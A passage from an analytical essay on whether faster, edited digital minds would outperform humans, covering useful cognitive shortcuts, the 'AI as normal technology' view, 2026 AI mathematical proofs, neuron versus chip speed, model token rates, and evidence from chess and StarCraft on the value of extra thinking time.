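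Much of their evidence comes from forecasting. In one comparison of 61 methods on 100,000 datasets, simple methods tended to beat more complex ones. In another, a rule that used only the most recent data predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends, which used 45 variables based on 50 million search queries.

These results support simple methods, but a simple method is not necessarily a human bias. Fabi and Hagendorff count common techniques against overfitting, such as stopping training early, as unrecognised cognitive biases. These techniques limit what a system learns from its data, but they are no reason to make it anchor on irrelevant numbers or change its choices when the wording changes. A closer example of a useful human bias is a spam filter whose designers gave it two human habits of inference, one of which is to assume that "if A then B" also means "if B then A". The filter outperformed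 existing methods on small, unbalanced sets of messages. That assumption is a logical error that proved useful, but this is only one example on a narrow task.

Another of Fabi and Hagendorff's examples shows how much a shortcut's usefulness depends on the environment. A neural network seemed to classify chest X-rays very well but failed on images from a new hospital. It had been relying on a metal marker specific to the first hospital, not on signs of pneumonia. They regard the shortcut as reasonable for the data the network had, but it is useless to a doctor at the second hospital, and the network could not detect the change. They call their proposal tentative, and it is best read as a suggestion about where to look for useful shortcuts.

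### What changes with a larger budget

Gigerenzer's group and supporters of resource rationality disagree about what makes a shortcut good. A research report from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where the group was based, rejects the idea that bounded rationality means optimising under constraints. It describes the mind as a toolbox of simple rules that work well whether or not an optimal method exists. In the anchoring model, by contrast, a good shortcut is the one that is optimal once the effort of thinking is counted.

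Neither position denies that a mind with more resources could do better, and the best strategy for such a mind may differ from the best one for a human. In the anchoring model, bias shrinks as steps require fewer resources, and in the bias and variance example, the flexible rule does better once there is enough data. A 50-move method for the Rubik's cube is excellent for somebody who has to remember it, but a computer that already has the 20-move solutions doesn't need it.

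This view differs from Sotala's mainly on what happens if an upload edits out a bias without gaining speed or data. If it still ran at human speed, removing anchoring could mean spending longer on every estimate than the extra accuracy was worth. If it replaced take-the-best with a rule that weighed every clue, it might predict worse. On this view, an upload should gain speed and data before deciding which shortcuts to give up.

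## The view that tools, knowledge and the outside world matter more

Both views so far explain human performance mainly by what goes on in the brain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on what lies outside it. Modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, a difference Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge and tools. They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, because they don't think intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

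If human power has grown enormously while the brain has stayed the same, slow neurons and a small working memory can't have set a fixed limit on that power. But this doesn't show how much more a different brain would have done with the same tools. A factory can double its output by buying better machines even if a slow operator still limits how much each machine produces.

### Three kinds of limit

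Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people have important limits, especially slowness, which they say is why computers are so much better at chess. They argue that most work needs neither fast sequential calculation nor fast reactions. When a task does need speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

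In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and knowledge limits (as in medical research). One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving a person a thousand times as long to think. A chess player would find much better moves. Someone writing a letter of complaint might improve it only a little, because there is a limit to how clear a letter can be. A medical researcher still wouldn't know whether a new drug worked if nobody had given it to patients.

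Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* makes a similar argument. Chess has simple, fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a program stronger. Translating a document or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge.

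However, knowledge can be missing in two ways. Before a drug trial, nobody knows the result. After the trial, a doctor may still not know it because they haven't read the paper. A digital mind that had read most of the medical literature would avoid the doctor's problem without running any experiments. It would be in the same position as people only when nobody knows the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that on some tasks people are already close to the best possible performance, and that chance causes most of the remaining error. Suppose trained forecasters have an average squared error of 0.20, and chance accounts for 0.18 of it. A perfect forecaster could remove only a tenth of the error. If chance accounted for 0.05, a perfect forecaster could remove three quarters. The argument depends on how much of the error is due to chance, which is hard to measure.

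Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that they never meant biological ability. They argue that modern forecasters have data, training and software that people on the savanna lacked, and that the limit moves when, for example, polling improves. They also think forecasting needs fairly little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can make forecasts almost as accurate as the data allow.

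This answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't establish how much more can be learned from the data. A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten compares the problem to weather forecasting. Nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but forecasters can now predict it six days ahead, a major improvement since 1990. Someone in 1990 could easily have mistaken the forecasting errors of the time for pure chance. There is probably a limit to prediction, but it is unclear whether it is close to the current best or far beyond it.

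### Comparing a machine with a person who has tools

Engineers designing a bridge write down intermediate results to spare their working memory, use computers for the arithmetic, and rely on colleagues to catch mistakes. A test that takes away these aids exaggerates what a machine would add to real work, so it is fairer to compare the machine with a person who has them.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and count AI as one of the tools. They see no useful sense in which AI "is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that this is roughly true by definition, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it.

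Chess is a problem for this view. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov developed "advanced chess", in which each player has a computer assistant. He wanted to free players from worrying about memorisation and small mistakes, according to the magazine Distillations. According to oliviahelens, Kasparov was still arguing in 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers, although the human had stopped being useful around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person in a chess team can now do little better than defer to the machine, but they regard chess as unusual.

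It helps to compare the AI first with a person working without it, and then with a person and the AI working together. Suppose a person with ordinary software scores 60 on some task, an AI alone scores 80, and the two together score 90. The AI outscores the person by 20 points, but the person still adds 10 points to what the AI can do alone. If the joint score fell to 80, the team would still match the AI, but the person would be adding nothing. A team can even do worse than its AI if the person overrules good advice.

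The prediction about forecasting holds up better under this test than the general claim about intelligence. The prediction compares AI with trained people who have, at most, "simple automated tools", so AI could beat them. The 2025 guide makes the comparison a little less clear by adding that advances in AI may improve both sides.

Machines can use tools too. In another essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future language model that is superhuman at chess because it downloads and runs a chess program. Paper, software and databases narrow the gap between people and machines only to the extent that people gain more from them than machines do.

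### Whether thought alone can produce knowledge

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Experiments produce contradictory results, which require more experiments, and cells take days, months or years to show an effect. In physics, he says, researchers a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

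Kelly argues that a digital mind could not simply replace real-world tests with simulations, because a simulation runs faster than the real process only by leaving something out. Someone then has to check whether the missing part mattered, and that check takes as long as the real process. He does accept that simulations can pick out the most promising ideas and that AI can speed up science.

Kelly is right that some questions need new data, but he overstates this with his collider example. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with a new theory, not a new measurement. Thought can therefore produce knowledge when the evidence already exists but nobody has understood it. But many physicists accepted the theory only after astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse in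 1919.

Protein structure is a more recent example. oliviahelens writes that predictions of how proteins fold had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Researchers were already using computer programs for this, so AlphaFold outperformed people who had tools, and it did so without cells growing any faster. But it depended on a large collection of structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so Kelly's objection is strongest where no such collection exists.

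### Organisations as minds

Institutions also extend what people can do. A company, for example, can design and build an airliner, which no single engineer could do. According to Sotala, James Bach argued in 2010 that companies, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI would make organisations more powerful without changing anything fundamental.

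Sotala replies that hiring more people adds parallel power but not serial speed. Organisations also have a mixed effect on bias. Peer review can catch one person's errors, but groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, can add new ones.

A further weakness is that small groups inside an organisation can take over its goals. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that people in large groups tend to leave shared work to others because one person's contribution makes so little difference. Small groups find it easier to act together. Ten people whose jobs depend on a failing project will fight to keep it, while their ten thousand colleagues each lose too little to bother opposing them.

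These faults might persist in an organisation of digital minds. Sotala concedes that uploads might co-operate no better than people do, so a company of fast, unedited uploads could still suffer from groupthink even if its meetings were quicker. Copies of a built system would have less reason to form factions if they all shared one goal.

Bach could also answer that organisations will employ digital minds themselves. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are likewise sceptical of sweeping predictions that artificial general intelligence will dissolve human institutions. But if a company relies on digital minds for serial speed, the digital minds do the fast reasoning. The company may keep its name and legal form while its human staff contribute less and less of the thinking.

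### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 change

In 2026, AI systems solved many long-standing mathematical problems. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, reports that OpenAI published hundreds of findings within a few months, many of them on problems that had stumped the best mathematicians for decades or even centuries. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said: "They have annihilated my field of research." By December, AI had also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and solved problems of similar stature, according to Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*.

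Neither chance nor missing data can explain why people had failed to find these proofs. Mathematics, unlike most sciences, is not experimental, as the Oxford mathematician András Juhász notes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). A proof follows from the axioms whether or not anybody has found it. The mathematicians also had paper, computers, libraries, universities and the work of their predecessors. AI still outperformed them, and human performance in this field was far below the limit.

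It is less clear which human limit mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise speed, but oliviahelens argues that speed is not what limits theorem proving. An AI might succeed by trying more ideas, keeping more of an argument in view or combining results that no single person had read. Each of these would overcome a human limit rather than one inherent in the problem, but we can't tell from a finished proof which of them made the difference.

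Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that relatively few tasks are like this, since research mathematics is a small part of the world's work. But before 2026, many people would have said that research mathematics depended on insight and taste, and would have grouped it with writing rather than chess. The proofs make it harder to trust anyone's judgement, including Narayanan and Kapoor's, about which other tasks have plenty of room for improvement.

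Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who name a feat that would change their minds, then name a harder one when AI achieves it. Narayanan and Kapoor named forecasting and persuasion in advance, so they can fairly stand by those tests. Their guide also says that a new breakthrough shouldn't make readers more sceptical of their views. That is reasonable for their main thesis, that AI will affect society slowly even if its abilities advance quickly. It is much less reasonable for the claim that human limits rarely matter, because a breakthrough of this kind is direct evidence against it.

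Some mathematicians think proofs were never the main point. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Braverman wants mathematicians to ask what they want to happen, as well as what will happen to them. People may well continue to choose which mathematics matters, but that would be because they care about the choice, and it wouldn't show that they reason better than machines. Juhász thinks the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both.

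Kelly's point about experiments still mostly holds after the proofs. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) records that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases. The result shows that, with a suitable outside force acting on the fluid, a solution can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it accurately before then, and finding out exactly where they fail requires measuring real water.

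## Do machines think faster than people?

Proponents of all three views agree that the brain's parts are slow, but estimates of how much faster machines think as a result range from no faster at all to a million times faster. Much of the disagreement is about whether to time a single switch, a word of text or a finished piece of work.

### Neurons and transistors

According to a passage by Bostrom that AI Impacts reprints, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 gigahertz (2 billion cycles a second), which is 10 million times as fast. Axons carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while the parts of a computer can communicate optically at the speed of light, which is 2.5 million times as fast.

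The firing rate also explains Bostrom's limit of about a hundred sequential steps in a second of thought. A neuron firing 200 times a second produces a pulse every 5 milliseconds. If each step in a chain of neurons takes that long, the chain can complete 200 steps in a second, or 100 if each step takes 10 milliseconds. People can recognise a familiar object in about half a second, so the brain must do so in roughly 50 to 100 sequential steps.

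A processor goes through 2 billion cycles a second, but in each cycle one of its cores might add only a few pairs of numbers. A neuron combines signals from a thousand or more others before it fires, so a neural step and a processor cycle involve very different amounts of work.

### The factor of 10,000

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this difference in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They take a transistor that switches a billion times a second and a fast neuron that fires a hundred times. They then assume that the work of one spike, as neuroscientists call a single pulse, takes 1,000 transistor operations one after another:

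1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a person would get through more than a year of thinking in an hour.

The 1,000 counts only operations that have to happen in sequence. Imitating a neuron might take a million operations in all, but a chip that could do a thousand of them at once would still finish in a thousand steps. The extra operations would require more transistors but no more time. So a critic who objects that a neuron does far more computing than a transistor also has to show that the computing can't happen in parallel.

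Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as an illustration of what physics allows, not as an estimate of what it would take to simulate a whole neuron. Their 1,000 operations cover passing a spike along, including changes in its strength on the way, but not working out whether the neuron should fire. They say they would be surprised if that needed a chain of much more than a thousand switches, because biology tends to compute in parallel. Their guess is reasonable but unproven. The transistors in the calculation exist, but nobody has built a machine that uses them this way, so the factor of 10,000 doesn't describe any actual AI.

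### From clock speed to words

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) works out how fast a language model can run on a real chip. Most models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but no useful part of the model's work fits into one tick. Fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the chip's nearest cache and 200 to 350 ticks from the next one.

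Most of the work consists of matrix multiplications, in which the chip multiplies large tables of numbers together. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the whole chip takes at least 100. A large model might have 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each that have to follow one another. The time for one token is then

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

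so the model can produce at most 50 tokens a second in sequence. Erdil notes that this is not too far from human reading speed. Serving many users at once raises only the throughput.

Erdil also estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 20 watts of power, and that Nvidia's later H100 chip does about the same on 700 watts. Since producing a token takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, a machine with the brain's capacity could in principle produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time think faster than people, and suggests comparing total operations instead.

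Erdil's calculation is a good answer to anyone who infers the speed of thought directly from clock speed, but his conclusion goes too far. A commenter on the post points out that 50 tokens a second is perhaps 20 words a second, while a quick typist manages one or two. On Erdil's figures, the model also completes 50 × 200 = 10,000 matrix multiplications in sequence every second, compared with about a hundred steps for a brain. The resulting factor of 100 is very rough, because a matrix multiplication isn't equivalent to a step between neurons. It still suggests a real advantage in serial speed, though far less than a factor of 10,000.

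The limit of 50 also depends on the owner wanting to use the chip efficiently. If all 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could produce about 1,100 tokens a second. This would waste most of the chip's capacity, so it would make sense only for somebody willing to pay a lot for speed.

### Chips built for speed

One commenter under Erdil's post suggested giving each connection in a network its own multiplying circuit, much as the brain has a synapse for each connection between neurons. The commenter thought this could run a network one or two million times as fast as the brain. It would also take a great deal of silicon, since a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 chip has.

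According to one reply, the circuits of a machine with 10¹⁵ connections would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to cross one kilometre, so the whole machine couldn't stay in step at more than about 300,000 cycles a second. The commenter assumed that a brain runs at a thousand cycles a second, so the machine would still be about 300 times as fast, though well short of a million times.

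*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists less drastic ways to speed up a model. Engineers could merge several layers into one wide layer, train the model to reason in fewer words, run the chips faster with heavy cooling, or build the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) permanently into the circuits. The essay's guess is that together these changes could cut the time for a programming task from 1.5 seconds on an already fast chip to about 10 milliseconds. Nobody has tried them all together, and some would probably make the model worse.

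A more immediate way to gain speed is to move less data. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, explains that a GPU must fetch the model's weights from separate memory for each new token. Er writes for Cerebras, a company that makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on each. The weights stay on the chips, and only the results of each layer move to the next. A brain works similarly, since a synapse both stores and applies the strength of a connection.

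### Why neurons are slow

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that neurons are slow because slowness saves energy. Every signal uses energy, so a brain that sent a thousand times as many signals each second would need about a thousand times the power. Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, half of Erdil's figure, and runs at up to about 1,000 cycles a second. An equally efficient brain would need 10 kilowatts to run at a million cycles a second. At a billion, it would need 10 megawatts and, if it were of normal size, would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

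A fixed supply of power can run a large memory slowly or a small memory fast. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better for an animal that has decades of experience to store. Synapses also save energy by computing where they store information. He calculates that moving a brain's worth of connection strengths 3 centimetres, as a GPU would have to, takes almost 3,000 joules, so doing it a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

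This makes it hard to speed up a single mind by adding GPUs. Cannell estimates that one GPU from 2021 had enough arithmetic power to run a brain-sized network at brain speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand GPUs would have enough memory, and enough arithmetic power to run a thousand copies of the network, but each copy would still run at about brain speed.

Cannell's argument explains why neurons evolved to be slow, but it doesn't set the same limit for machines. If power rises in proportion to speed, a brain running 10,000 times as fast would need about 100 kilowatts. The heat would kill a person, but that is little power for a large data centre. However, nobody can yet build hardware as energy-efficient as the brain.

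Some defenders of the factor of 10,000 prefer to argue from heat. On Cannell's figures, a GPU gives off about a thousand times as much heat per unit of surface area as a brain. The brain had to evolve within limits on food and cooling, whereas engineers can run chips on power from power stations and cool them with pumps. So the two sides largely agree that speed requires energy, but disagree about how much speed a digital mind could put to good use.

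Cannell also claims that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, but *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this. If the brain is far from those limits, future machines might be both faster and more energy-efficient than it is. Neurons could still have evolved to be slow because that saved energy with the biological materials available.

People can't think faster by using more energy. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues found that the brain uses only about 5 percent more energy during demanding mental tasks than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). If the brain uses 20 watts, that is one extra watt. Users of language models, by contrast, can now pay for faster thinking.

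### Token rates in 2026

Leading models still run at close to Erdil's 50 tokens a second in ordinary use. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 69 tokens a second. It measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 in one test and 71 in another. Claude Opus 5 runs at 52.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Some services are much faster, as the table shows. The figures come from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) and *Fast mode for API Customers*, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, and the programmer Simon Willison's blog (*16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*).

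| Service | Speed | What the user gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times the usual rate | Six times the usual price |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | Up to 2.5 times the usual rate | A higher price |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 tokens a second | Open only to selected customers at launch |
| Mercury 2 | 939 tokens a second | Not among the most capable models |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,200 tokens a second | A smaller model than GPT-5.3-Codex |
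| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 tokens a second | A small model from 2024, with its weights stored less precisely |

Until recently, the usual way to get a very fast answer was to use a smaller model. Willison asked GPT-5.3-Codex and the smaller Codex-Spark to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Codex-Spark finished far sooner, but its pelican looked like a duck merged with the bicycle. The Taalas chip gives up even more for speed. Its designers built it for one model, so a customer who wants a better model needs a new chip.

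Ultrafast is more significant because it runs one of OpenAI's strongest models of the summer of 2026. It is up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, and Er reports no loss of quality. The equipment is scarce, but the supply of fast tokens is growing. In November, Cerebras began using GPUs to read the user's text and its own chips only to write the answer (Talpade, 2026, *Cerebras Launches Disaggregated Inference*). This produces five times as many tokens for the same power, at the same speed.

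These rates show that models can run faster than Erdil's 50 tokens a second. That figure was roughly the speed companies could offer while sharing ordinary chips among many users, and it mostly still is for the largest models.

### Ten bits a second

Tokens are an awkward unit for people, who don't think in them. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measure human behaviour in bits per second instead. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits. Zheng and Meister find that people convey about 10 bits a second.

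One of their cases is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information. At 2 words a second and 5 characters a word, the typist's rate is

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which carry more information than ordinary text. Their fingers could go faster, so something other than finger speed seems to limit them.

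Another case is blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, hardly moving, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is about 11.8 bits a second (65 ÷ 5.5).

Some activities are further from 10 bits a second. People memorise a long string of binary digits at about 5 bits a second, speak at 39 and recognise objects at 30 to 50. All these rates are tiny compared with what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second. With 6 million such cells, one eye has a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits a second, more than 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

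That ratio compares how much information an eye could transmit with how much a person's actions convey, and a brain may do a lot of processing to choose between a few actions. A driver who decides whether to brake conveys at most one bit, but has to interpret a whole street scene first.

The estimate also leaves out most unconscious control of movement, such as the constant adjustments someone makes to many muscles while walking over loose rocks. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so they treat small variations in how hard a typist strikes the keys as noise. They assign fast sensory and movement signals to an "outer" brain and the few bits needed to control behaviour to an "inner" one.

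They do answer a related objection, that people may absorb large amounts of information unconsciously. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. If a kitten's brain learned perfectly that lines fall within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, it would gain only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This answers the objection well for learning what the world generally looks like, but it doesn't apply to keeping one's balance on rocks. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore a better measure of how fast people make deliberate choices than of everything their brains do.

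A model's output can be converted to bits per second by assuming that a token is about four characters long and each character carries 1 bit, so that a token carries about 4 bits. Claude Fable 5.1, at 69 tokens a second, then produces about 280 bits a second, or 28 times the typist's rate. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast produces up to 3,000 bits a second, or 300 times the typist's rate. If a token carried only 2 bits, which is plausible for repetitive text such as computer code, both models' rates would halve. On the other hand, the typist was only copying, and people usually write more slowly when they have to decide what to say.

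### Why tokens are not thoughts

By this measure, models write far faster than people. But a model may need much more text than a person to reach the same answer, so models don't necessarily think faster by the same factor. For example, a person can see at a glance that a cup is about to fall off a crowded desk. Suppose a model looking at a photograph of the desk writes 3,000 reasoning tokens to reach the same conclusion. This takes 50 seconds at 60 tokens a second, and 4 seconds even at 750. The model is faster with a long contract, because it can take in all the pages together while a person reads them one by one.

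Long reasoning can cancel much of the speed gained from a high token rate. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports figures from Artificial Analysis for Claude Fable 5.2, which led the firm's overall ranking in November. The model took an average of 45 minutes per task and more than four minutes to produce its first token. Across all the tests, it wrote 275 million tokens, almost four times as many as the median model. O’Shei gives no human times for the same tasks, so the model could be slower than an expert or much faster.

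A faster token rate also doesn't speed up everything a model does. Er reports that in Cerebras's tests, Ultrafast finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, although it can generate tokens up to 14 times as fast. If the full factor of 14 applied, then by Amdahl's law, writing tokens would have taken about 88 percent of the original time. The rest would be work that the new chips didn't speed up, such as running programs.

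A model can also become faster by needing fewer steps. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer for everyday work, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, versus about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. The two models generate tokens at fairly similar standard rates, so most of the time saved probably came from taking fewer steps.

A fair comparison would time people and machines doing the same task equally well. Another commenter under Erdil's post argued that AI has always been far faster than people at any task it could do at all. Someone objected that people usually say a machine can do something only once it can do it in a reasonable time, and gave the example of chess programs in 1997. On an ordinary computer, those programs could match the best human players only if they had far more time. They examined many more positions each second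 than any person could, but still took longer to find an equally good move.

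## How much is faster thinking worth?

A mind that thinks faster can reach the same answer sooner, or use the extra thinking time to reach a better one before a deadline. Reaching an answer sooner helps little if it then has to wait for something slower, and extra thinking time helps little if more thought doesn't improve the answer. Games give the cleanest measurements of how much extra thought improves a decision, because researchers can change the time available while keeping the same player. Research and programming projects show how much sooner work gets finished when the thinking is faster.

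### Chess programs with more time

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller made the chess program Komodo 9.3 play against itself, with one side getting twice as much time as the other. The program and the hardware were the same for both sides, so any advantage came from the time. He ran eight matches of 3,000 games each, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results. The table shows four of them. (Each side also got a little extra time per move.)

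| Time per game | Gain from doubling | Games drawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds against 10 | 144 Elo | 49% |
| 80 seconds against 40 | 112 Elo | 58% |
| 320 seconds against 160 | 93 Elo | 65% |
| 2,560 seconds against 1,280 | 51 Elo | 77% |

Together, the eight doublings multiply thinking time by 256 and add 766 points. That is a large improvement, but the last doubling added only about a third as many points as the first.

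Part of the decline may come from chess itself. When both sides play very accurately, most games end in a draw, even if one side has more time. Uri Blass, a regular on a computer chess forum, claims that the best programs now gain almost nothing from a doubling, compared with about 70 points in the past. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass asks whether more speed would still help in Go, or in a version of chess without draws. His figures come from a forum remark, not a measurement, but the question is a good one, because extra time can stop helping when a task has little room left for improvement, even if it would still be valuable on a harder task.

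Other estimates are similar. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a rule for the chess program Stockfish that gives about 99 points per doubling of speed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) looks at chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that ten times the computing power is associated with 242 more points, or about 73 per doubling. This second figure includes more than the effect of speed, because the newer programs also had better software.

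More search does not always make up for weaker judgement. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program rated 1,658 when it plays its neural network's top-ranked move without searching, 3,114 with 10,000 searches per move, and 3,251 with 100,000. The last tenfold increase in searches therefore added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the full one, reached only 2,873 with 100,000 searches, so it played worse than the full network did with a tenth as many. The smaller network needs less computation for each search, so a comparison at equal time would be more favourable to it.

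### People with less time

Nobody can speed up a person's neurons, but chess tournaments often give players less time. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, rates people's play by comparing their moves with those of strong programs, regardless of who won. In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), he tentatively estimates that top players lose 200 to 210 rating points when they have about a quarter of the usual time. That is about 100 points each time the time is halved, much the same as for a chess program. In championships that allow ten minutes less than that, the loss is 280 to 290 points.

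Individual players differ from the averages. Magnus Carlsen won the 2018 world championship in fast tiebreak games, and Regan measured his play in those games at 2,945, above his normal rating. The margin of error was 190 points either way because there were so few moves to judge.

The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst counted blunders in games between the same grandmasters at two speeds, about three minutes per move and under 30 seconds per move. Blunders rose from 5.02 per 1,000 moves in the slower games to 6.85 in the faster ones. Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial loss, but Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, doubts that it was. Players had less than a sixth of the time and made 36.5 percent more blunders, or fewer than two extra per 1,000 moves. He argues that blunders should have increased more if strong play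 depended mainly on working through possible moves one by one. Experts seem to rely instead on recognising familiar patterns, which takes little time.

The two measurements may be compatible. Gobet concedes that a computer's count of blunders includes only gross mistakes, while top players more often lose through small errors that add up. Regan's method also counts those small errors, so it could show a loss of 200 points even if blunders rose only modestly.

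Gobet also recalls a finding by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied how chess players think. After five seconds, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. An upload of that amateur running 180 times as fast might still understand the position less well than Euwe if both had five seconds.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied amateurs playing online chess with three minutes each for the whole game. The study used only positions with six pieces or fewer, because computers have solved all of these exactly. A blunder was any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The blunder rate rose sharply as players ran out of time, but it was fairly flat when they had more than about ten seconds left.

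In chess, the difficulty of the position affected how often players blundered more than the time they had left. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that were blunders. Players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than players of similar strength who had over a minute left but faced positions where that share was 20 percentage points higher. Stronger players also improved proportionally more with extra time, which suggests that speed is worth more to a mind that already knows what to look for.

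Players who spent longer on a particular move blundered more often, presumably because they slowed down when they were stuck, so the correlation doesn't show that thinking longer causes mistakes. Strangmüller avoided this problem by setting the thinking time himself, but he could do so only with a program.

Chess also differs from most work in that its rules are fixed and players can see the whole position. A gain of about 100 points per doubling is good evidence that speed can be valuable, but it doesn't show how much speed would help in other kinds of work.

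### Speed limits in StarCraft II and Dota 2

In a video game, a fast player can both think more and act more often. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players manage an economy and direct units, sometimes hundreds of them, in real time. In 2019 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar to about 22 actions every five seconds, because the game's designers had built the game around the limits of human hands.

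Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) also tried other limits in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a simplified training set-up with one map and one match-up. The ratings below are on an Elo scale where a player that never acts is rated zero.

| Limit on actions, compared with AlphaStar's | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
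| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

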